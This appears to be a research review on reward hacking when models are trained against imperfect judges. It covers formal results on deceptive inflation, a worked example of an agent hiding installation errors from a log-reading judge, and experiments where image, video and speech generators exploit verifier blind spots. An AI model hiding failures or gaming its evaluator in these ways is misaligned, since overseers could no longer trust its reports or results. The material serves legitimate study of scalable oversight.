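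To vary the prompts and the judge separately, Wang, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write new prompts and ranked ten generators on them, once with Gemini as the judge and once with GPT-5.6. The two rankings had correlations of 0.93 and 0.92 with the original ranking. These correlations are reassuring for rough comparisons, but the scores people gave the generators in the validation study ranged from 60.8% to 94.2%, so even a poor judge could put most of them in the right order. On that study's 1,200 cases, Qwen2.5-VL-72B accepted about 62% of the unmet requirements as met, and its ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with people's.

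## Formal results on evaluators with incomplete observations

What a policy learns from a judge depends on both the judge's error rate and whether the policy can gain by producing outputs the judge gets wrong. Lang and colleagues studied this mathematically for judges who see only part of what a policy does.

### What the judge sees and believes

In this model, the policy moves through a sequence of states, such as the successive positions of a robot and the objects around it. Each sequence s has a true return G(s), the total reward it should receive. The policy sees every state, but the judge receives only an observation O(s), such as one video frame per second. Different sequences can produce the same observation.

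The judge fills the gaps with beliefs. B(s′ | o) is the probability it gives to sequence s′ after observing o. The apparent return of s is the average true return of everything that might have happened, weighted by these probabilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all sequences s′

Suppose a robot drops a cup and picks it up again between two frames. A clean transfer has a return of 1 and a drop has a return of 0. If the judge thinks from the frames that a clean transfer is 90% likely, both sequences have an apparent return of 0.9.

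The judge compares observations using the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent returns in place of true ones. Ordinary training from preferences assumes the judge saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns the apparent return, and training favours the policy with the highest average apparent return.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent one, or zero if it doesn't. E⁺ is the average overestimation error over the sequences a policy produces, and E⁻ is the average underestimation error.

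Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, here the one that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher apparent return than the reference.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower E⁻ but also a lower true return than the reference.

Deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive. Overjustification is less familiar because it gives the judge more accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work, so that the advisor is well informed but there is no time to plan the next steps. Another example would be a robot that stops to hold every part up to the camera, if the delay does more harm than the reassurance does good.

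The main theorem in "When Your AIs Deceive You" applies to a policy that has the highest apparent return but not the highest true return. Compared with a policy that has the highest true return but a lower apparent return, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any sequence, overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent return minus true return. Write J for a policy's average true return and J_obs for its average apparent return. Then

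E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Let π be the policy that training favours and π* the truly best one. By assumption, π has the higher J_obs and π* has the higher J. Adding these two differences and substituting the equation above gives

[E⁺(π) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π)] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is, π shows deceptive inflation, and if the second is, it shows overjustification.

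This result follows almost from arithmetic. If a judge prefers the worse of two policies, it must overrate the worse one or underrate the better one, at least relative to each other. The argument therefore also applies to a judge that sees every frame but misreads some of them. However, it doesn't show how large the errors will be or whether training will find the policy that benefits from them.

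### A log file with a missing error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate both problems with a software agent whose judge reads only a log file. The agent installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Success earns 10 more points and failure loses 5. The agent can also use a command option that discards error messages. A failure hidden this way loses 6 points instead of 5, because users dislike hidden failures. After a success, the log looks the same with or without the option.

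If the log mentions only the drivers, either the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or it hid a failure, for a return of −5. Suppose the judge considers these equally likely. The apparent return of this log is −2, which is better than the −4 for a failure that appears in the log. If the installation succeeds half the time, the averages are:

| After installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return |
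|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA, report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training favours hiding errors, although reporting them is actually better. Hiding errors has an overestimation error of 1.5, compared with 0 for reporting them, so hiding them is deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious judge would fix this case, because with these rewards, reporting errors has the higher apparent return once the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6. In simulations, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted it would.

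But suspicion can also make things worse. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the judge is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, for a true return of 1, but the apparent return of stopping is −4.4. Attempting the installation and reporting errors has a true and apparent return of −2.5, the highest apparent return of the three options. This leads to overjustification, where the agent shows that it isn't hiding anything by attempting an installation that will probably fail.

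When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, ordinary training does not lead to the right policy, however suspicious the evaluator is. A hidden failure looks the same to the evaluator as stopping, and a success looks better, so trying with errors hidden always has a higher apparent return than stopping.

### Recovering the true return from the judge's beliefs

Ordinary training goes wrong partly because it assumes the judge saw everything. Given the judge's beliefs, a learner could try to infer the true returns from the apparent ones.

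In another example, an agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a Python library. A quiet success leaves no message in the log, so the judge can't distinguish it from skipping NumPy. Success is worth 5 points more than skipping, and failure, which does appear in the log, is worth 1 point less. If the judge is 90% sure that silence means success, it scores skipping NumPy at 4.5 points. A real attempt with a 50% chance of success scores only 1.75 on average, so ordinary training produces an agent that skips the installation and still gets credit for installing NumPy.

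A learner given the 90% figure can correct this. It can use other, unambiguous logs to calculate the value of skipping, then divide the extra 4.5 points by 0.9 to get 5, the true value of success. In the experiment, the corrected agent made the quiet attempt, which is the best policy.

In the CUDA example, the learner still can't determine the right rewards, even with unlimited data, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned on the option that hides errors. Suppose the judge considers the two cases equally likely. Rewards of 10 for both give an average of 10, but so do rewards of 0 without the option and 20 with it, so the judge would make the same comparisons under either set of rewards. If the learner settled on 0 and 20, the agent would learn to hide errors.

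Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*, and write it as

ker B ∩ im Γ

ker B contains the changes to the return that average to zero for every observation, given the judge's beliefs. im Γ contains the returns that can arise from adding up rewards for individual states. If the two sets share only zero, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy. The NumPy example meets this condition because unambiguous logs determine the return of skipping, and the judge's known belief then determines the return of a quiet success.

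In four test cases where ordinary training failed, the learner that knew the judge's beliefs found the best policy in three and still hid errors in the fourth. According to the paper, one of the three successes was luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

The learner would also have to know the judge's beliefs fairly accurately. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, but the factor relating the two can be large. If the judge in the NumPy example were only 10% sure that silence meant success, skipping would seem worth 0.5 points. A learner that assumed 5% would calculate the value of success as 0.5/0.05, or 10 points, which is twice the true value.

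Sometimes no feedback from the judge can lead training to the best action. Suppose two actions produce the same picture, except that the better one occasionally goes wrong and produces a different picture. If the judge prefers the usual picture, training favours the worse action because it produces that picture every time. If the judge prefers the other picture, training favours whatever action produces that one reliably.

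### Judges that see everything and misread it

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory in a way that better suits perception. A judge cannot realistically hold probabilities over whole sequences of states, so the paper describes the judge's beliefs as a list of features and how strongly each is present. The judge's score is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by how much the judge values the feature. The believed features can differ from the true ones even when the judge has access to everything, so the model covers misreading as well as missing evidence.

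A learner can sometimes work out what a judge values even when the judge misreads what it observes. If a judge wrongly believes that a robot has grasped a ball and gives it a high score, a learner that knows what the judge believed can attribute the score to grasping instead of what the robot really did. The learner can determine the judge's values without ambiguity if the judge's beliefs across all observations vary enough that adding and subtracting them can reproduce every true combination of features. A judge that never notices extra fingers fails this condition, because its scores contain no information about how bad an extra finger is.

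However, the learner must also know the true features. In a simulation, a program can read them directly, but for an ordinary photograph, someone or something has to perceive them correctly. A developer with a system that could do this would still need a judge for questions of value but not perception. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of large pretrained models to represent the judge's beliefs, but they haven't tested the idea.

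More data can't replace accurate perception. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a learner that has to estimate hidden states from its own imperfect model of the environment. The paper's bound on the error in the learned reward has one part that shrinks as people make more comparisons and another, which comes from the imperfect model, that doesn't.

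Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that someone has to specify the beliefs by hand, which is impractical when agents work in free-form language. In their alternative, a monitor reads the whole run and reports any deception, and a verifier checks the report. The monitor earns c points for correctly exposing deception and zero for correctly reporting that there was none. It loses c points for any other report. The agent receives a penalty proportional to the monitor's score.

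With a perfect verifier, this leads to honest behaviour if the average penalty for deception exceeds what the agent gains from the judge's errors. In the CUDA example, that gain is 1.5 points and half the attempts fail, so a penalty of more than 3 points for each hidden failure would be enough.

The guarantee still holds with an imperfect verifier if the penalty remains large enough and the verifier's average score for a report is always off by less than c/2. High average accuracy isn't enough, because the error must stay below this limit for every possible run and report. A verifier that consistently misses a thin trace on a circuit board will reject correct reports about that trace and break the condition. Li and colleagues got good results with small language models on role-playing, search and shopping tasks, but these tasks don't test misperception of images or sound.

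### When errors move to details the judge misses

A judge's average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a judge filters 100 captions, of which 20 contain a false claim. It catches 60% of the false captions and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. It accepts 76 true captions and 8 false ones, so 9.5% of the accepted captions are false, compared with 20% before filtering.

If the errors move to small details, where the judge catches only 5% of them, it accepts 76 true captions and 19 false ones. Of the accepted captions, 20% are false, the same share as before filtering.

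In general, if a share f of captions is false, and the judge rejects a share c of the false ones and w of the true ones, the share of accepted captions that are false is

f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − w)]

This is lower than f only if c is greater than w. The difference c − w is 0.55 in the first case and 0 in the second. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the same difference determines the outcome of reinforcement learning with a noisy verifier. If it is positive, wrong answers die out and the verifier's errors mainly slow learning. If it is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. The analysis assumes fixed error rates, so it doesn't cover errors that change over time.

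Suppose, for example, that 12 of the 20 false captions are wrong about large objects and 8 about small details. A judge that catches 97% of the first kind and 5% of the second catches about 12, or about 60%. Of the roughly 8 false captions it accepts, 7.6 on average are wrong about small details. If a policy is trained on the accepted captions, its training data will contain many errors about small details but almost none about large objects.

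This alone doesn't produce the second case. If the policy stops making large errors and makes no additional small ones, only 8 of its next 100 captions will be false. The filter can no longer improve them, but they are already better than the original captions. 20 will remain false only if the policy makes more small errors than before. This could happen if the judge rewards extra detail that it can't check, and the judges Zou and colleagues tested preferred more informative answers.

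Experiments on text show that a policy can learn to exploit a verifier's errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty verifiers. Random errors only delayed learning, but when the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled. A visual judge that accepts "seven birds" for a picture of eight makes a similar mistake.

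Errors don't always spread in this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied wrong acceptances already present in a set of software tests and found that training didn't amplify them in any of three model families. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the outcome depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce what triggers the error.

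Their review also includes a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. This drop is almost as large as the one in the calculation, but it comes from comparing different models rather than following one model through training. Gupta and Joshi note that there is still no theory of how training responds to errors that a policy can exploit, so the calculation can't predict which of the two cases will occur.

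### Which assumptions fit judges of images and sound

Lang and colleagues' theory fits best when a judge receives a fixed selection of the evidence, such as one video frame per second or only the last screenshot of an agent's run. A glitch between two sampled frames is then much like an error message missing from the log.

The assumption that the policy sees everything is less realistic, because a captioner or a robot can also misperceive. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses a more general framework in which the person and the AI each receive their own observations. Whether the policy sees everything may not matter much for training, because a policy can learn to add plausible details without being able to tell which are false.

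Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, which excludes cases where the AI tells the judge what happened. Captions are such a case, and their wording can influence what the judge believes about the picture. Treating the caption as part of the state solves this problem formally, but the learner would then need to know how every wording changes the judge's beliefs.

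The theory also assumes that the judge chooses according to expected return. Many model judges instead favour a response because it is shown first or second, which no belief about the image can explain.

The theory fits worst when a judge perceives correctly but ignores what it perceives. Suppose a photograph shows a blue car, and a judge scores a caption highly even though it calls the car red. If the judge believes the car is red, a learner that knows this can infer that the judge values correct colours, and can then reward captions that say "blue". But if the judge says "blue" when asked directly and still scores the red caption highly, it has no false belief to correct for, so the learner concludes by the same method that colour doesn't matter.

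The theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification still applies to such a judge, because it depends only on the difference between the judge's scores and the true returns. But to use the correction, a developer would have to replace the judge's stated beliefs with the beliefs its verdicts imply, as Khanbayov and Kurban do when they define a judge's reading as the value its verdict uses.

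Even then, we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether a judge fails to use the colour or doesn't value it. Lang and colleagues point out that a learner can't infer from people's choices both how they choose and what they value without further assumptions. When the question is whether a car is blue, developers know they want the right answer, so they can supply that assumption themselves.

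## Training experiments with judges that misperceive

To find out when a policy learns to exploit a judge's mistakes, researchers train it on a flawed proxy reward. They then compare the trained policy with the starting model, using an oracle they trust more than the reward.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues trained four sizes of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model received an image and a request, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The researchers first trained every model on example responses, then used the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO with one of three rewards.

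### Three rewards for one task

The outcome-only reward scores the decision to answer or refuse, not what the answer says. Refusing a risky request earns 3 points, and answering it loses 3. Answering a harmless request earns 1.5 points, and refusing it loses 1.5. Each word also subtracts 0.01 points.

The right decision always earns more than the wrong one, but a policy that can't tell risky requests from the rest should refuse whenever the chance of risk is above one third. In the training set, 234 of 649 requests (36%) were risky. Before the deduction for length, refusing everything would earn 0.12 points on average, and answering everything would lose 0.12.

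The answer-aware reward gives less weight to the decision and adds a bonus of up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. A response that contains a share c of the reference's words earns 3√c points, so a quarter of the words earns 1.5. The program doesn't use the image, and it would give "the bench is not blue" all 3 points if the reference were "the bench is blue".

The evidence-aware reward adds a list of about 19 things visible in each image, which a larger Qwen model wrote in advance. A response earns up to 0.75 points for using words from the list and loses up to 1.6 for words found in neither the list nor the reference. If the list has "dog" and "table", a response can say the dog is on the table without penalty, even if it isn't. But the word "puppy" is treated as an invention unless the reference uses it. CHAIR's word matching has similar weaknesses.

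### What the models learned

The oracle was Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model. The *reward hacking rate* is the share of a trained model's responses that the oracle classifies as hacking. The *newly rewarded failure rate* is this share among only the responses that the training reward scores higher than the starting model's response to the same request.

Suppose 30 of 100 responses are hacks. Reward went up on 50 of the 100 requests, and 20 of those 50 got hacks. The hacking rate is 30% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 40%, so the gains in reward went disproportionately to bad responses.

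The table gives hacking rates in per cent.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware, keywords | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked less, and the answer-aware reward reduced hacking at every size. Including borderline requests raised the 2B model's hacking rate to 48.1%. The outcome-only reward gives 2 points for refusing these requests and 0.5 for answering them.

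In several settings the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the hacking rate, so Yao and colleagues conclude that training creates failures. However, the newly rewarded failure rate is calculated without checking whether the starting model's response was any better. For example, if both models refuse a harmless request and the trained one uses fewer words, the reward goes up and the refusal counts as newly rewarded.

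Directly comparing responses from before and after training gives better evidence. The oracle scored both on a scale from 0 to 10. With the outcome-only reward, the 32B model's response got worse on 54.9% of requests, and its average score fell by 0.64 points. With the answer-aware reward, 26.4% got worse and the average rose by 0.22 points. Some of the decline with the outcome-only reward may come from the deduction for length, because that reward does not favor detailed answers.

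The training algorithm also affected hacking rates. In a separate stress test, one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points and most other responses lost 1. RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, learned to collect this reward fastest and had hacking rates of 67% to 68%. GRPO learned more slowly, and its rates stayed between 48% and 53%.

### Whether the verifier's reliability explains the results

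The first two rewards show what happens when nothing checks the image. Only the evidence-aware reward tries to check it. With keywords, this check raised hacking at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Each difference is only about 7 to 11 of the 320 test responses, so chance could explain any one of them, but a real effect is more likely because hacking rose at all four sizes.

Yao and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about charts, using a vision-language model to check whether each response fitted the image. This check lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable.

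That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the verifier's reliability. The keyword check ran on the safety task and the model check on charts, so the task could explain the difference. Ruling this out would require running both checks on both tasks. The model-based reward also drops the penalty for unlisted words, and that penalty could have caused some of the harm on the safety task.

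The chart verifier and the oracle were also the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B. If it misreads a label, training can reward the misreading and the oracle can then mark it correct. The oracle receives a reference answer, which would expose some but not all of these errors.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the keyword reward taught models to name objects without using them. But the oracle's instructions define hacking mainly as generic answers and unnecessary refusals, and don't list false claims about the image. The higher hacking rate therefore doesn't show that the models described images less accurately.

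Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, give some independent evidence that the quality of the check matters. They collected written facts about the images in mathematics problems, such as the length of a line in a diagram. A language model judge, which never received the images, then checked how many of these facts the model being trained stated correctly in its reasoning. A manual check found 96% of the facts accurate. After training on only 1,442 problems, the model beat strong competitors on most benchmarks.

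The researchers started from the observation that models can reach the right answer while misreading the image. One model referred to a triangle that wasn't in the diagram and still guessed the answer. A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce this behavior. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes this kind of guessing from text as a primary pattern of reward hacking in multimodal models.

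Xiao and colleagues also report that answer-only training didn't significantly change how well two models perceived images. The test used 50 problems, and each model's performance before and after training differed on only six. The result would have been significant only if all six differences had been in the same direction, so the test could easily have missed a useful improvement.

### Image generators and distorted objects

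When the policy generates an image, the judge has to detect flaws in the image itself. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the image generator Janus-Pro with three rewards. HPS predicts which images people prefer. Grounding DINO, an object detector, looks for the requested objects. ORM is a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

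Each reward gave the images a recognizable style. HPS led to vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. With Grounding DINO or ORM, the generator drew simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, and appearance scores fell. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier scores, but the colours still looked unnatural.

Distorted objects appeared with every reward. They included misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To see why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each pairing a clean image with one that people had marked as distorted. A tie counts as half a correct choice.

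| Reward | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Distorted image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS did little better than chance. Grounding DINO and ORM had similar accuracy, but because they gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. When their scores differed, they scored the clean image higher about three times out of four. These two rewards therefore rarely penalise distortion, though they don't encourage it either. For example, a racket with a bent frame still counts as a racket, and if the bend doesn't change the score, GRPO has no signal to train against it.

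Hong and colleagues also argue that generators exploit this blind spot, but the evidence for that is weaker. The next table gives GPT-4o's realism ratings on the WISE benchmark, with and without ArtifactReward, their distortion detector.

| Training reward | Small model | With ArtifactReward | Large model | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
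| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Every reward, even without ArtifactReward, made the small model's images look more realistic to GPT-4o. On the large model, HPS and Grounding DINO each lowered realism, though some of the drop with HPS may come from the colours of the images it produced. The distortions therefore seem mostly to have survived training, and it is less clear that training caused them.

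ArtifactReward is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model that answers whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. If p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities it gives to the two answers, the reward is

p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

The researchers had a program repeatedly rewrite the question, using about 200 labelled images, until the model's answers separated clean images from distorted ones. They did not retrain the model. The final question lists things to look for, such as blending errors and odd placement, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate surrealism.

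Adding this reward raised realism in every setting and usually helped images match their prompts a little better. It also lowered GPT-4o's aesthetic ratings of images from HPS-trained models, from 0.61 to 0.55 for the small model. All these grades come from models, and GPT-4o misses visual errors, so people still need to confirm the gains. ArtifactReward also scored the distorted image higher in about a fifth of the test pairs, and a model trained for longer might learn to exploit those errors.

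A judge can also identify an error correctly but teach the generator something else along with the correction. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that learn from a critic's improved prompts instead of its scores. If a picture shows three monkeys when the user asked for four, the critic might write a new prompt with four monkeys on a mossy log at sunset. The researchers told one critic to favour sunsets, and after five rounds of training, sunset lighting appeared in over 80% of the generator's test images, up from 2.2%.

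They largely prevented this by filling in the critic's sentence twice, once with "four" and once with "three", and training only on the difference between the two. The log and the sunset are the same in both versions, so they cancel out, and sunsets stayed below 4%.

### Videos that stop moving

Many video rewards include a measure of temporal consistency, which is higher when neighbouring frames are more alike. The measure penalizes flicker, but it gives a frozen video a perfect score.

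Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, tested rewards on edited videos and three altered versions of each. Two of the altered versions repeated frames, one more than the other, and the third repeated the first frame throughout. The table shows how often an altered version scored highest.

| Reward | Altered version scored highest |
|---|---|
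| Composite of appearance and temporal consistency | 97% |
| The same composite without temporal consistency | 62% |
| VideoScore-v1.1 | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion quality only | 98% |
| VideoReward, match with the text only | 22% |

Three of the four candidates are altered, so choosing at random would select an altered one 75% of the time. Choosing by the overall score of VideoScore or VideoReward gives a rate close to that, which suggests that lost motion has little effect on these scores. The composite and VideoReward's motion score tend to be higher for videos that have lost motion. In direct comparisons, by contrast, 25 human raters chose the original over the mildest alteration in 96% of votes.

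When the researchers trained UniVideo, a video generator, on the composite, its videos came to reflect the preference. Motion fell by 61%, while a measure of how well the videos matched their prompts improved. This resembles what Lang and colleagues' theory calls deceptive inflation.

The one exception was a second generator, CogVideoX-2b, which produced 19% more motion after training on the composite, although it produced 42% less after training on VideoScore. That test used only eight source videos. Picking the highest-scoring of several ordinary outputs also caused no comparable loss of motion.

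The researchers then looked for information about motion in the internal features of their own base reward model. A linear probe distinguished frozen videos from originals 96% of the time, but its accuracy on the two milder alterations was only 53%, about the same as guessing. Unlike the colour of the blue bananas, the information needed to detect these milder alterations seems to be missing, at least in a form that a simple probe can read. Further training on the same input didn't help, and the model still preferred the original over the mildest alteration only 47% of the time.

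Adding new input did help. Li and colleagues gave the reward model the difference between each frame and the next, and trained it to reject slowed videos. They also trained it to reject videos with random jitter, so that it wouldn't simply prefer more movement. The resulting model never ranked an altered version highest on the main test, and it agreed with the majority of raters on 87% of pairs, compared with 32% for the composite. With this reward, motion rose by 1% in UniVideo and 9% in CogVideoX-2b.

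Other teams have run into the same problem. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) reports that applying an image reward to randomly chosen video frames lowered a motion score by more than ten percentage points. The reward model judged frames one at a time, so it had no information about movement. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that rewards for preference and visual quality can favour nearly static videos, and that an explicit reward for motion corrects this.

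Updating the judge during training doesn't always stop the generator's outputs from getting worse. *CoRe* (2026) retrains the reward model alongside the generator, which should help with the kind of drift that affected GenEval. With a fixed target score, the number of test videos with clear motion still fell from 49 to 41 out of 72 (68.1% to 56.9%). The reward model scored both real and generated videos at about 0.55, while the target was 0.9, so training kept pushing the generator towards a score it never reached. Rewarding a relative gap instead of a fixed score removed the drift.

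### Broken physics and deformed bodies

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained the video generator HunyuanVideo using the motion-quality score from an existing reward model, VideoAlign, as the reward. The score rose, but the videos still contained deformed bodies and physically impossible events.

Their own reward model learned from people's pass-or-fail labels on single videos. Five annotators agreed on 77% of these labels, compared with 55% when choosing the better of two videos. Training on this reward raised a separate measure of how realistic the people in the videos looked from 0.843 to 0.900. Training on VideoAlign's score instead raised it to 0.870.

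SoliReward also changes how the reward model learns. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training teaches the model to score passing videos above failing ones but doesn't limit how far apart the scores of two passing videos can be. If the model happens to give higher scores to bright lighting, one passing video can score far above another that is just as good. SoliReward adds pairs of passing videos as ties, which pulls their scores together.

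Suppose a group has two good videos and two bad ones, with scores of 5, 3, 0 and 0. GRPO converts these to about +1.4, +0.5, −0.9 and −0.9, so it reinforces the first video three times as strongly as the second. If training with ties changes the scores to 4.1, 3.9, 0 and 0, GRPO converts them to about +1.05, +0.95, −1 and −1, and reinforces both good videos similarly. This helps less when all four videos are good, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies any remaining differences.

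The reward model trained with ties was 78.3% accurate, and the one trained without ties was 77.6% accurate. But the generator scored 0.900 for human realism after training on the first and 0.869 after training on the second. Two judges can therefore agree with people about equally often and still give different results when used to train a generator.

### Speech that loses its intonation

Developers often train speech generators with a transcription reward. A speech recognizer transcribes the generated audio, and a program counts the differences from the intended text. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) reports that training on this reward gave the lowest error rate of any version tested, but the pitch became less varied and listeners found the speech unnatural.

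Even when the recognizer transcribes every word correctly, the transcript leaves out most of what makes speech sound natural. "You're leaving" can be a question, a complaint or a plain statement, but once the program removes punctuation, all three have the same transcript. If a flat reading is slightly easier to transcribe, it will earn a higher reward.

The researchers added a reward for sounding like the reference speaker. The voices became more similar, but transcription errors rose substantially, and the model sometimes kept generating audio long after it should have stopped. Adding a second reward doesn't necessarily correct the problems caused by the first, particularly if it also fails to measure the quality that was lost.

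Ordinary transcription can hide mispronunciation. The Japanese characters for "today" have two readings, *kyō* and *konnichi*, and a recognizer that writes standard Japanese may produce the same characters for both. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) therefore has the recognizer write kana, a script that shows how words sound. *SwanVoice* (2026) similarly uses a recognizer of individual sounds and tones for Chinese.

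These rewards check pronunciation more closely but don't measure the intonation of a whole sentence. Neither does *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026), a system from October that combines word errors with similarity to the speaker's voice.

*EmphTTS* (Li, Rech and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a speech generator for emphasizing the right word, using GRPO to train the part that decides how long each sound lasts. Emphasis improved, and listeners significantly preferred the result to most of the alternatives. Emphasizing the right word is a much narrower goal than natural intonation, but the result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to flatten speech.

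### Training without clear hacking

Some experiments with visual judges do not end in reward hacking. In *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs that animate physical events, such as a ball rolling off a ramp. Vision-language models judged each animation by answering at least four yes-or-no questions about it, and the language model earned a reward only if every answer was yes.

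Three judges from different model families voted on each animation during training, and a fourth model did the testing. The share of a 7B model's animations that passed rose from 4.4% to 11.1%. For a 32B model, the chance of at least one pass in eight attempts rose from 43.1% to 72.2%.

People then checked the test judge's verdicts. On the 7B model's animations, they agreed with it 88.2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 88.7% afterwards. On the trained 32B model's animations, they agreed with it 86.9% of the time. The researchers conclude that there is no clear evidence of hacking.

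For the 7B model, agreement is a weak test because the judge accepted only about 11% of the animations. It disagreed with people on about 11%, so in principle every animation it accepted could have been wrong and the agreement would have been nearly the same. The share of accepted animations that people also accepted, before and after training, would be more useful.

Still, the result is encouraging, and there are reasons to expect less hacking in this setup. The policy controls the picture only through a program, and a program that doesn't run gets no reward. The drawings are simple, so judges have less fine detail to miss, and training lasted only 150 steps. Using different judges for training and testing also makes it less likely that a quirk of one model explains the improvement.

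Wang and colleagues also tried a judge that read the code but never saw the animation. The reward again rose steadily, but the trained policy did worse than one trained with judges that watched the video, even though those judges perceived it imperfectly. The researchers suggest that the text-only judge approved programs that looked correct but produced a faulty animation or none.

### Optimistic and pessimistic verifiers

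In all these experiments, the oracle may be wrong as well. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a non-visual task. A language model reads a description of an access request and explains why a set of rules allows or blocks it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can calculate exactly which of ten features, such as the user's role, determined each decision.

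The true reward is high when an explanation cites the features that mattered and leaves out the rest. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on this reward and on several flawed versions of it. They call a verifier *optimistic* if it scores explanations above their true reward on average, and *pessimistic* if it scores them below.

One optimistic verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features could never lower the score under this rule, so by the end of training the model cited about eight of the ten features, even where three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true reward instead raised the true score to 0.87.

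A verifier that checked only the decision did less damage. Nearly every explanation already had the right decision, so all attempts in a group usually earned the same reward. GRPO-style training learns nothing from such a group, and 137 of 150 steps had no effect. The true score ended at 0.71. Random errors mostly weakened learning, and using a language model as the judge did no clear harm.

Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes by testing each verifier before training. They measured its *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. They also checked whether it was optimistic and ran a short trial to see how often its reward reached the maximum. The padding problem returned in all ten replication runs and was statistically clear in seven. The amount of harm varied, and the researchers could not explain why.

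Ranking the two verifiers by selection error alone would have put them in the wrong order. The one that checked only the decision had an error of 0.50, no better than guessing, and the one that encouraged padding had an error of 0.21. But the second verifier's mistakes all favoured padding, which the model could easily do more of.

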